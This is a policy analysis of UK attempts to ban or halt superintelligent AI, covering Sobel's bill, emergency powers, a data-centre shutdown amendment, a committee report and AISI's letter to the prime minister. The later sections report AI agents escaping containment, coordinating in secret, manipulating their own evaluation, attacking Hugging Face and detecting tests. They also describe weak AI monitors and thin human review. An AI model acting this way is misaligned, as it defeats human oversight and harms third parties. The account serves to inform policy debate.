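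No law can make other countries agree, and a reluctant government could satisfy much of this duty by organising meetings. But it would have to publish its negotiating aims in the first annual report. The bill would also require ministers to tell Parliament directly every year whether they would propose a moratorium, which they did not do when Lord Hunt asked them in January.

### ControlAI's campaign and the September letter

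Sobel's bill came out of a long lobbying campaign by ControlAI, which approached parliamentarians one by one, mostly without an introduction, and asked them to sign a statement. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said at the time that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence.

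*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which draws partly on the group's own data, counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Only 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so roughly 47 were MPs, or about 7% of the Commons. The others belonged to the devolved legislatures. The campaign had also recruited Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, whom Fortune (2026) described in July as leading the effort.

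The signatories warned that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian could sign the statement and want only compulsory safety tests, which Labour had more or less promised in 2024, so the number of signatories does not measure support for a ban. Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former AI minister, signed the statement.

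The letter to Burnham on 11 September is better evidence, because its signatories asked him directly to back Sobel's bill. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, both signed. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing".

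The signatories were an unusually broad group for a bill with so little chance of becoming law. But 70 people are a small share of the two Houses, and signing a letter does not mean accepting every clause of the bill. A signatory might well support the treaty without knowing that a researcher who left AI agents working over a weekend could face life in prison.

Sobel had argued in July that the bill would force the government to face the threat, and that the danger would grow the longer ministers put off international talks. ControlAI describes a UK ban as a first step towards an international agreement and is working with legislators in other countries. Pinsent Masons noted that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a similar ban in the United States, but thought a Republican-majority Congress was unlikely to pass it. Sanders introduced the ban later that month.

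### The refusal and its reasons

The government had already decided against supporting the bill when the letter arrived, so the signatories were asking Burnham to reverse that decision. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, Stan reported that ministers did not think the bill was the right approach.

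At around the same time, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when he spoke in the Commons, where the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about Anthropic's decision to withhold its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported his remarks alongside a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

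"Not the right approach" is a judgment about method, and it could mean that ministers rejected any ban, disliked criminal penalties, or wanted other countries to act first. The October proposal to let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems may be one of the narrower measures they were exploring, because it overlaps with the draft's inspection powers, but it would not prohibit anything. According to Breese, the government was still struggling that month to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, so ministers may have refused the bill before settling on an alternative.

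The government gave a clearer reason when it rejected a different idea that week, an emergency power to shut down data centres. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if the same systems remained available or companies built them elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The same objection applies to Sobel's bill, perhaps with more force, because the draft doesn't criminalise work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, where the leading American companies mostly train their models.

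The bill would reach beyond models trained in Britain, because it counts an activity as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place there. If Google DeepMind's researchers in London designed a model and the company trained it in an American data centre, the company could still be liable. This would give Britain some influence over one of the world's leading laboratories. Google might respond by moving the researchers abroad, in which case Britain would lose both the influence and the jobs.

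The sponsors do not claim that a British ban would be enough, so they included a duty to seek a treaty. Banning superintelligence at home first might make a treaty more likely, because it would give British negotiators a worked-out legal text and show that they would accept the limits they were asking of others. But Britain would be giving up something it was hardly in a position to build, as Narayan himself had said at Labour's conference, where he also claimed that copyright law already barred it. American or Chinese negotiators would therefore not be very impressed.

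But Narayan's point also weakens the government's case. If no company could build superintelligence in Britain, banning it would do the country very little harm. The main harm would come from the rules on skills and automated research, which affect work that does happen in Britain, and from any companies that left because of them. Ministers could have offered to support the treaty duty with a much narrower ban, but they are not known to have done so. Nor did they explain in September why the government could not at least seek the international agreement.

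### The second reading that did not appear

The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) did not include it among the 22 private members' bills listed for that day, and it was not among the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December.

The lists contain no explanation. The cause may be purely procedural, since an MP can move a bill to a later date and the Commons cannot give a second reading to an unprinted bill. Sobel probably lost little, because the first bills on the list for 13 November concerned planning and cancer care, and a ten-minute-rule bill further down would almost certainly have run out of time.

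The bill's absence from the list makes the government's refusal slightly harder to interpret. Before the bill dropped off, ministers may have agreed the formal position that civil service rules require. If they did not, the refusal consists of what the government told journalists in September, which is weaker evidence of a considered decision than a minister's speech against the bill would have been.

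### Where the parties stand

The disagreement over a ban is more within parties than between them. A Labour MP introduced the bill, and Labour ministers refused it. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed the September letter as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their parties to a ban.

The Conservatives' position is particularly hard to determine. Their spokesmen in Parliament had dismissed the idea that hostile states would obey international rules and warned against a one-sided moratorium, but Sir John Whittingdale, a former Conservative minister, backed ControlAI's campaign. The Liberal Democrats had asked for an AI safety agency, which could exist with or without a ban.

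Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake came closest to the bill's aims. Mansfield reported in October that Lake wanted limits on superintelligence both in the UK and by treaty.

Restore Britain, a right-wing party led by the MP Rupert Lowe, has called for an international pause. A pause could stop training runs that a simple ban on superintelligence would allow, depending on where governments set its threshold, and it would end sooner. Ministers' best objection to Sobel's bill was that companies would carry on abroad. An international pause is meant to prevent that, so ministers could not answer Restore Britain's call by repeating what they said about the bill.

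## What British law can stop: training, models and data centres

At Labour's conference in September 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence through its shortage of power and data centres and its copyright law. If he was right, the imagined company with the 90-day training run could not lawfully start, and ministers would hardly need new powers to stop it.

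### Whether Britain has the machines

Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Narayan put Britain's data-centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. The former science department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and the forecast for 2030 is between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts. These figures cover all kinds of data centres. There is no known reliable figure for Britain's share of the computing power used to train frontier models, but the electricity supply gives a rough idea of what is physically possible.

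The imagined run takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. Each chip is assumed to have a rating of 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieve 40% of that in practice and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

- Chips needed: 6 × 10²⁶ / (90 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 193,000
- Power needed: 193,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 270 megawatts

That is a little under a fifth of Narayan's 1.4 gigawatts, and newer chips would need less. The company would have to fit out a site rather than just rent one, because most British data centres run websites and business software and have nowhere near this many AI chips. This is a serious obstacle in 2026, but a company with enough money could overcome it.

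The government is also spending money to end the shortage, so it can't be called a ban. The AI Growth Zone at Culham might one day reach 500 megawatts, well over what the imagined run would need. In the same interview, Narayan said he wanted more capacity by 2030 so that Britain could build "a minimal level of sovereign capability". As Breese pointed out, nobody agrees on how much computing power superintelligence would need, so ministers could not say at what point the shortage would stop protecting anyone.

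According to Narayan, London-based Google DeepMind trains its models abroad, and Google does not disclose which data centres it uses. British law therefore applies to the people who design some of the world's leading models, but probably not to the data centres where those models are trained.

### Copyright as a limit on training

Training a language model involves copying text, and copying a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, but only for non-commercial research, and they must acknowledge the source unless that is impractical. A university can rely on the exception to study how English has changed, but a company training a model to sell needs licences, its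 own material or work that is out of copyright.

The imagined company needs 50 trillion tokens, about as much text as 375 million books of 100,000 words each. Licences for that much text would be hard to negotiate. John Buyers, the CMS lawyer who called Narayan's claim overstated, told Breese that the minister was in practice referring to the "commercial difficulty and expense" of getting the rights. The company could spend less on licences by using public-domain text, openly licensed code or text written by other AI models.

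Copyright law could make training expensive without prohibiting it. Training on unlicensed work is unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners who sued might prefer to settle for money. A court could order a company to stop using their work, but ministers do not decide whether owners sue.

Copyright law also doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer would break the law by training a harmless chatbot on pirated novels, but might legally train a model that could attack hospitals if it used licensed code. The Act does not distinguish between model architectures, although Narayan described it as covering models "based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's language models.

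Parliament could remove the obstacle for reasons unrelated to safety. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favoured letting companies train on published work unless the owner objected. In evidence on AI and copyright published by UK Parliament, a committee member told ministers that the overwhelming majority of respondents wanted AI companies to pay for training data, and that very few supported any new exception. The existing rule may therefore last, but only because musicians and publishers want it to, so whether it helps to prevent superintelligence depends on the outcome of a dispute about royalties.

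### What the Getty case decided

Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Breese that no leading British case settles whether training on unlicensed work infringes copyright. *Getty Images v Stability AI* came closest. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text.

Getty dropped its most important claim, about the training of Stable Diffusion, because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claims about the images that the model produced. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in Britain with an infringing copy that someone else may have made abroad. The High Court rejected this claim in November 2025 because Stable Diffusion did not store the copyrighted works, so the model was not an infringing copy.

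The judgment neither confirms nor refutes Narayan's claim about training in Britain. He can fairly cite the Act, since its exception plainly does not cover commercial training. But the ruling weakens his broader argument, because copyright owners cannot use this route to keep out a model that a company trains abroad and then offers in Britain. Copyright law gives developers a reason to train abroad, and models trained there are harder for British officials to inspect or stop.

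### Powers that already exist

Buyers said British law had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". But ministers and regulators have powers, written for other purposes, that might let them stop part of what an AI company does.

| Law | Stopping a training run | Stopping a release | Stopping a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully | The same, for personal data that the service uses | Only the unlawful use of data |
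| Online safety | No | A court can block a service that breaks its duties on illegal content | No |
| Rules for particular sectors | No | A regulator can bar a product, such as a medical device that contains the model | No |
| National security and investment | No, unless the run depends on a takeover | No | Ministers can block or undo a purchase |
| Planning | No | No | Ministers can refuse permission to build one |
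| Civil contingencies | In an emergency | In an emergency, within the UK | In an emergency |

Data protection law has the best record of affecting a major AI model. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. This showed that one country could get a foreign company to withdraw a model, at least where the company wanted to keep its customers. But the complaint was about privacy and children's access, and OpenAI restored the service after making changes to address it. The order did not slow development of the next model. If Britain's Information Commissioner were worried about cyber attacks, he or she would have to find a breach of privacy law before acting.

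The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is much broader, lets ministers make emergency regulations that can prohibit specified activities and confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. Ministers could in principle use it to stop a training run, seize the chips and ban British companies from offering the model.

This power applies only to an emergency that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or come from war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. The need for new rules must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to rely on. The regulations lapse seven days after they are put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They last for up to 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Any offence they create can carry at most three months in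 prison.

An AI system that was shutting down the power grid would almost certainly meet these conditions. The case would be harder if a model had only shown in a laboratory that it could do this, because its owner could argue that no emergency was about to happen. The Act is therefore most useful after a model has begun to do harm, but supporters of a halt want to act before then. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might hesitate to use them after an alarming test.

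The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, was concerned about some of the same weaknesses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the committee published in September 2026, examines problems that start in design and development, before deployment.

### Sobel's shutdown amendment

Sobel tried to create a more direct power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him write the amendment and describes it in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in the United Kingdom to shut down during AI security and operational emergencies. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

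The bill already covered data centres because of the cyber risks they faced, a minister told the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would also let ministers order the organisations it covered to take steps against cyber threats to national security, for instance by isolating a high-risk system. Sobel's amendment would add a power for cases where the danger came from an AI system running inside the data centre.

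The amendment also defines superintelligence as AI that can by itself compromise national security, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The bill he introduced in September instead defines it by its power to defeat the authorities of the state. Upending international stability is a demanding test. If the shutdown power applied only to systems that met it, a minister might lose crucial hours establishing that a model could do so. A power that covered any serious AI emergency would be easier to use and to misuse.

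Peers asked for similar powers in early September as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a last-resort power on 11 September, saying that the United Kingdom "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Sobel's amendment is not known to have come to a vote, and it had little chance of passing without ministers' support.

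The government's reason, that dangerous models would remain available or be built elsewhere, is correct about most of today's frontier models. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) makes the same point in its headline, which continues "created in the US". But Sobel had not claimed that his power would turn off AI everywhere. If a system running in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, shutting the data centre would help, even if other dangerous systems existed abroad. The government's argument shows that the power would often be useless, but it doesn't show that Britain should not have it.

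The stronger objections concern the harm a shutdown could do. A large data centre has many customers, so shutting one down to stop a single model could also cut off hospitals, banks and public services. Ministers might be slow to give the order, and an unnecessary shutdown could itself cause an emergency. A narrower power to disconnect one customer would avoid much of this harm if the operator could identify the right machines and the AI system had not already copied itself elsewhere.

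British dependence on foreign technology makes blocking a model even more damaging. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign suppliers. An amendment MPs proposed in June would have required the government to publish a strategy on that reliance, according to *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (Computer Weekly, 2026). If the health service came to depend on one American model, a minister might be unable to block it without endangering patients, even if the law allowed it.

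Ministers preferred to use the bill to learn from incidents. On 19 October they tabled their own amendment, the new clause that would let officials inspect AI companies and test their systems. It was meant to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and an industry consultation would follow. The clause could produce the evidence needed to halt a model, but Parliament would still have to decide who could order a halt.

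### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for stronger powers. It opened a long inquiry into AI on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials.

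The first report came five weeks later. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so the government could not dismiss it as an opposition document. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. No definition of acceptable harm or of the thresholds for risk.
2. No legal power to obtain access to models.
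3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
5. No evidence of safety required before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
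10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee called for a regulator that could pause or ban models. It noted that AISI's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee action when "public and company safety assessments differ". In those cases, the company's assessment currently prevails.

A power to halt models depends on closing several of the other gaps first. A regulator needs access to a model to find a danger, and a threshold to judge whether the danger justifies a halt. The committee said decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Leaving these decisions to government would reverse the arrangement made at Seoul, where each company set its own threshold and promised to halt if it was reached.

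Ministers would have to set a threshold, which would be difficult. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A threshold that any model could cross by writing good software would stop nearly everything, and one that required proof of an imminent catastrophe would take effect too late.

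Incident reporting matters for the same reason. A regulator with the power to halt a model could not use that power in response to an incident it did not know about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. According to the business committee's report, Britain has no mandatory reporting.

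The seventh gap concerns deployment, so a power that only filled it might not cover training. The imagined company could continue training to day 90 and face the regulator only when it wanted to use or sell the model. Training comes under the fourth gap. To stop the run on day 60, a new law would also have to let the regulator enforce conditions on training, which would be a conditional halt set and enforced by the state.

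The committee did not think that a regulator would be enough. It proposed five approaches together:

- laws aimed at known risks
- a duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- an international convention

The committee also acknowledged that American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's legal reach develop most frontier models. Ministers had used this to reject a shutdown power, but the committee used it to argue for both domestic rules and a convention.

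The committee also answered the worry that regulation would hold back growth. Citing OECD estimates, it said that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy and make it as much as £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that people would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The argument is plausible, but the figures estimate the total AI might add and do not show how much of that depends on safety rules. A hospital, for example, may well want proof that a diagnostic tool works without caring who regulates training runs.

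By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so its answer is due in January 2027. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI was going wrong and intervene. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed this and said it echoed the committee's report. Burnham did not say which law would give anyone the power to intervene.

### A dangerous model from abroad

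Suppose an American company gives AISI a closed model two weeks before launch. AISI finds that the model can break into hospital networks and disable them without human help. AISI tells the company, which disagrees about the danger and decides to launch the model anyway.

Copyright owners could do little, because the company trained the model abroad and the High Court has rejected the argument that such a model is an infringing copy. The Information Commissioner might find a breach of privacy law, but perhaps not within two weeks. Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act to ban the model's sale and use in Britain if they could show that an emergency was about to happen. AISI's tests would be their main evidence, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

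Under Sobel's amendment, a minister could shut down any British data centre running the model, but the company could then serve British customers from another country. The regulator the committee wants could forbid the model's release in Britain without disturbing the data centre's other customers, and a company with a large British business would probably obey.

Even if the developer fully complied with a block on releasing a model in Britain, the country would be only partly protected, because a criminal abroad could buy access there and use the model against a British hospital. The block would still make the model harder for criminals in Britain to use and stop British firms from giving it access to sensitive systems. It might also lead other governments to ask why Britain had acted. But hospitals would need stronger defences whether or not the regulator blocked the release.

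An open-weight model would be harder to stop. A British regulator could punish companies that used it, but no order could recall the copies that people had downloaded. The model would have to be stopped before publication, and only the company developing it or that company's government could do that.

### A dangerous model trained in Britain

Suppose AISI is testing an early version of the imagined British company's model. On day 60 of training, the model breaks out of its sealed environment and tries to disable a hospital network. The company thinks it can fix the problem and wants to finish the remaining 30 days.

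If a company trains a model in Britain, its staff, chips and model are all within British jurisdiction, so the objection that development would continue abroad is much weaker. A copyright claim would still depend on whether the company had licensed its data, and would take too long to stop the training run. A privacy order might interrupt the run, but over personal data rather than the model's dangers, and the company could resume after removing that data.

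The Civil Contingencies Act would give ministers their best existing chance of keeping the chips idle. The attempted attack is better evidence of an approaching emergency than a test score. If Parliament approved, 30-day regulations could keep the chips idle from day 60 to day 90. After that, ministers would need to make new regulations or let the company restart. The Act is meant for urgent, temporary problems, so it is a poor basis for keeping a model off indefinitely while scientists work out how to control it.

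Sobel's amendment would let a minister shut the data centre that night, which would also stop everything else running there. The committee's regulator would be better suited to a longer halt, as long as its powers covered training. It could order the company to stop this run and set conditions for resuming, while other work in the data centre continued.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so stopping the chips would leave the half-trained model intact. At two bytes for each of its 2 trillion parameters, it would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could take the drive to a data centre in another country and continue training there. Emergency regulations could let officials seize the copies as well as the chips, but ministers would have to include the copies in the regulations and act before anyone sent one abroad. A permanent regulator would need the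 same power.

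## Human control as the limit: the Burnham government

British law gives ministers few ways to stop a dangerous model, and by early December 2026 the Burnham government had not asked Parliament for a power to halt AI development. It was relying on cyber defences, testing and a planned international agreement. On 30 November Burnham said the agreement's core principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Read strictly, this principle might require companies to stop work on more powerful models immediately, because AISI had just told him that current safety techniques might not be good enough for such models.

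When Burnham took office in July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with "a sharpening geopolitical environment". AI soon became both a domestic and a geopolitical issue for his government.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In his written statement of 7 September, Narayan described how AI agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer. In each case, people gave an agent a task and left it for hours or days to decide how to complete it. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents opened an unintended communication channel and used it to coordinate for several days. Some agents tried to get people to do things for them in the real world.

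Narayan attributed much of this to how developers and testers had set up the work. Some had deliberately weakened the safeguards or set tasks that could not be completed as instructed. Others had told the agents that they were in a simulation, and the agents carried on as if that were true after they reached the real internet. These are good reasons not to assume that a finished product would behave the same way, but they are less reassuring about development, where all the incidents happened and Britain's rules on the use of AI do not apply.

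He also said that every organisation affected had met its own country's cyber security standards. The main failure was therefore in how people had contained the agents, yet most of the new money was for protecting potential victims. Narayan listed £210 million for the cyber security of public services, £90 million for the wider economy, and £115 million for two programmes, one on biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. On containment, he promised to consider whether existing cyber standards and guidance should be clearer or stronger.

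He warned of a risk to public safety if AI's capabilities outpaced the techniques for controlling it. Twelve weeks later, AISI told Burnham that capabilities could outpace those techniques on the current course.

### The laboratories' call for a slowdown

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. British governments had long argued that rivals would not hold back, so this gave ministers an opening to support a slowdown. No minister is known to have endorsed or rejected Amodei's call.

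Narayan came closest to answering it at Labour's conference, when Fortune asked him about a related warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that AI developers sincerely feared their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Narayan said he took such warnings seriously and that countries had to strengthen their defences. But he thought anyone predicting extinction had to make some very large logical leaps. He was more worried about cyber attacks, the spread of tools that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and models that went beyond what people had asked of them.

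His preference for defences follows from that ranking. A hospital can improve its network security and keep paper records as a backup. It is much harder to think of a defence against a system that nobody can control, so people who consider that danger likely want to act before anyone builds such a system. Narayan disagreed with them mainly about the danger a pause is supposed to prevent.

He also told Fortune that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". Testing had been the government's main alternative to a pause since 2023. He wanted to supplement it with stronger defences and a set of G20 principles, but did not ask for a power to halt anything.

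Burnham had been harsher about the companies the week before. He told the United Nations General Assembly that frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk", Ahmed reported, and offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests. The laboratory heads were already asking for a slowdown, so Burnham could have proposed terms for one as a broker, but he is not known to have done so.

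OpenAI had already shown that a laboratory could stop. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. This was in practice a conditional halt, though the Seoul pledge is not known to have triggered it. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, and British officials had no say in when it could restart.

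### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

In his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan came closer to promising a law. He compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that governments needed expert institutions as well as laws.

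The comparison also supports the people who want a law. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectorate and gave it rules to enforce, barring most textile mills from employing children under nine and limiting the hours of older ones. AISI has the experts, but Britain has no limit on frontier training for them to enforce.

Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to "legislate wherever necessary". This promise commits the government to very little until a minister says what would make a law necessary. It looks even weaker given Jonathan Reynolds's later view that no single country could pass an AI law.

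Narayan justified working through the G20 by saying that companies were openly distributing increasingly capable models, so Britain could not be "an isolated island". The same reasoning applies to a pause.

He said that AISI would publish a paper that afternoon with the government's initial view of where it wanted progress on technical standards. He presented this as the start of AISI's contribution to the G20 work. Such standards could make a limit enforceable. If countries agreed on how to test whether a model can escape from containment, they could also agree that no company may continue training a model that fails the test. Without that second agreement, the company would decide whether to continue after a failed test.

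### What AISI told the prime minister

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They cited figures from the companies.

For every day of their own work, OpenAI's researchers each directed an average of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter. The agents completed without human help almost half of the research tasks that lasted several hours. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

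People were still doing much of the work, which limits how fast it can go. Suppose AI does a share *p* of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast:

| Share of the work done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This is a simplification, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and experiments take computing time whoever designs them. But it shows why recursive self-improvement worries people more than AI assistance does. The last few tasks that need a person slow down everything else, so progress could become very fast once AI takes them over. A rule that kept people involved at every stage would therefore also limit the speed of progress.

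De Zoete and Burnikell worried that people would lose oversight as development sped up. They wrote that AI systems could do more and more of the research "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Their main evidence came from tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although AISI had tried to disguise the tests. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model behaves in tests as it normally does, though the result does not prove that its suspicion made it behave better.

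AISI also tested how well Astra could supervise another AI model. Astra missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning. Plausible explanations may have misled it. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI because there is too much for people to read, so an unreliable supervisor is a serious weakness.

Figures that ai-monitor took from the letter show the scale of that work. About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. If 1% of the flagged records contained something serious and the readers chose their 50 at random, they would have a 60% chance of finding none of it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Real reviewers presumably do better by starting with the most worrying records, but they depend on the monitor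 to identify those records.

OpenAI missed a much larger failure in July, when about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

### How certain the letter was

De Zoete and Burnikell called it highly uncertain whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involved. They believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about that too.

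They were less hesitant about the state of safety research, writing that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its developers intend. Current techniques had "significant limitations", and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This leaves open whether the techniques will work on such systems.

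The letter also gives ministers a reason to hurry. Clear evidence of recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way", according to the letter as quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026). A government that waits for such evidence before legislating could therefore be too late, so "wherever necessary" is a poor test for a danger of this kind.

The premise is open to doubt. Two weeks before the letter, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, called recursive self-improvement a "speculative" concept. He was also suspicious of an estimate, which AISI later cited, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had commissioned the estimate from the evaluator METR and redacted the most useful evidence. It was also about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and would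 benefit if investors thought its technology was accelerating.

Salvaggio's objection applies to the companies' figures but not to AISI's own tests of Astra, since AISI has nothing to sell. Those tests concern the difficulty of supervising existing models, which would be a problem even if progress did not accelerate.

### Burnham at the Liaison Committee

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. Liam Byrne asked how he would improve the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks and deal with systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham says he had taken considerable advice before answering. He wanted MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI".

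Burnham read out two passages of AISI's letter. He sounded surer than AISI when he added that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI, but the transcript shows that they were Burnham's own, and CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also attributed them to him.

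The one new figure Burnham gave MPs was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and he thought its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Some of the rise in reports may reflect greater alertness, but the rise is large for a single month. It is a better argument for stronger defences than for a pause, because the attackers used existing models.

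Burnham said the aim should be to get the most benefit from AI. He spoke of health research and productivity, and did not want to create "a sense that all is doom". He credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI. He said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom but would have a "convening role" at the G20, in a period when governments would have to make the crucial decisions. The King had also been bringing people together on the subject and was to host a session at the palace.

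Byrne then pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with the prime minister's principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly. He said some had told him "that intervention is needed" and that even they were worried that AI was accelerating without "the guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". This was the nearest he came to answering the September call for a slowdown. He took the companies' alarm as support for guardrails, a much broader idea than slowing down.

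Byrne did not ask in either question whether Burnham would support a pause, and Burnham did not mention one when he set out his principles. Self and The Straits Times reported no questions about a pause from anyone else at the session. Burnham is not known to have endorsed or ruled out a pause that day.

He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked them how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, but its announcement did not include their answers. The announcement described the new Cabinet committee as a way to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Cabinet committee decisions bind all ministers, so the committee could settle the government's position on a halt, but its remit covers growth as well as safety.

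### Four guardrails and five measures

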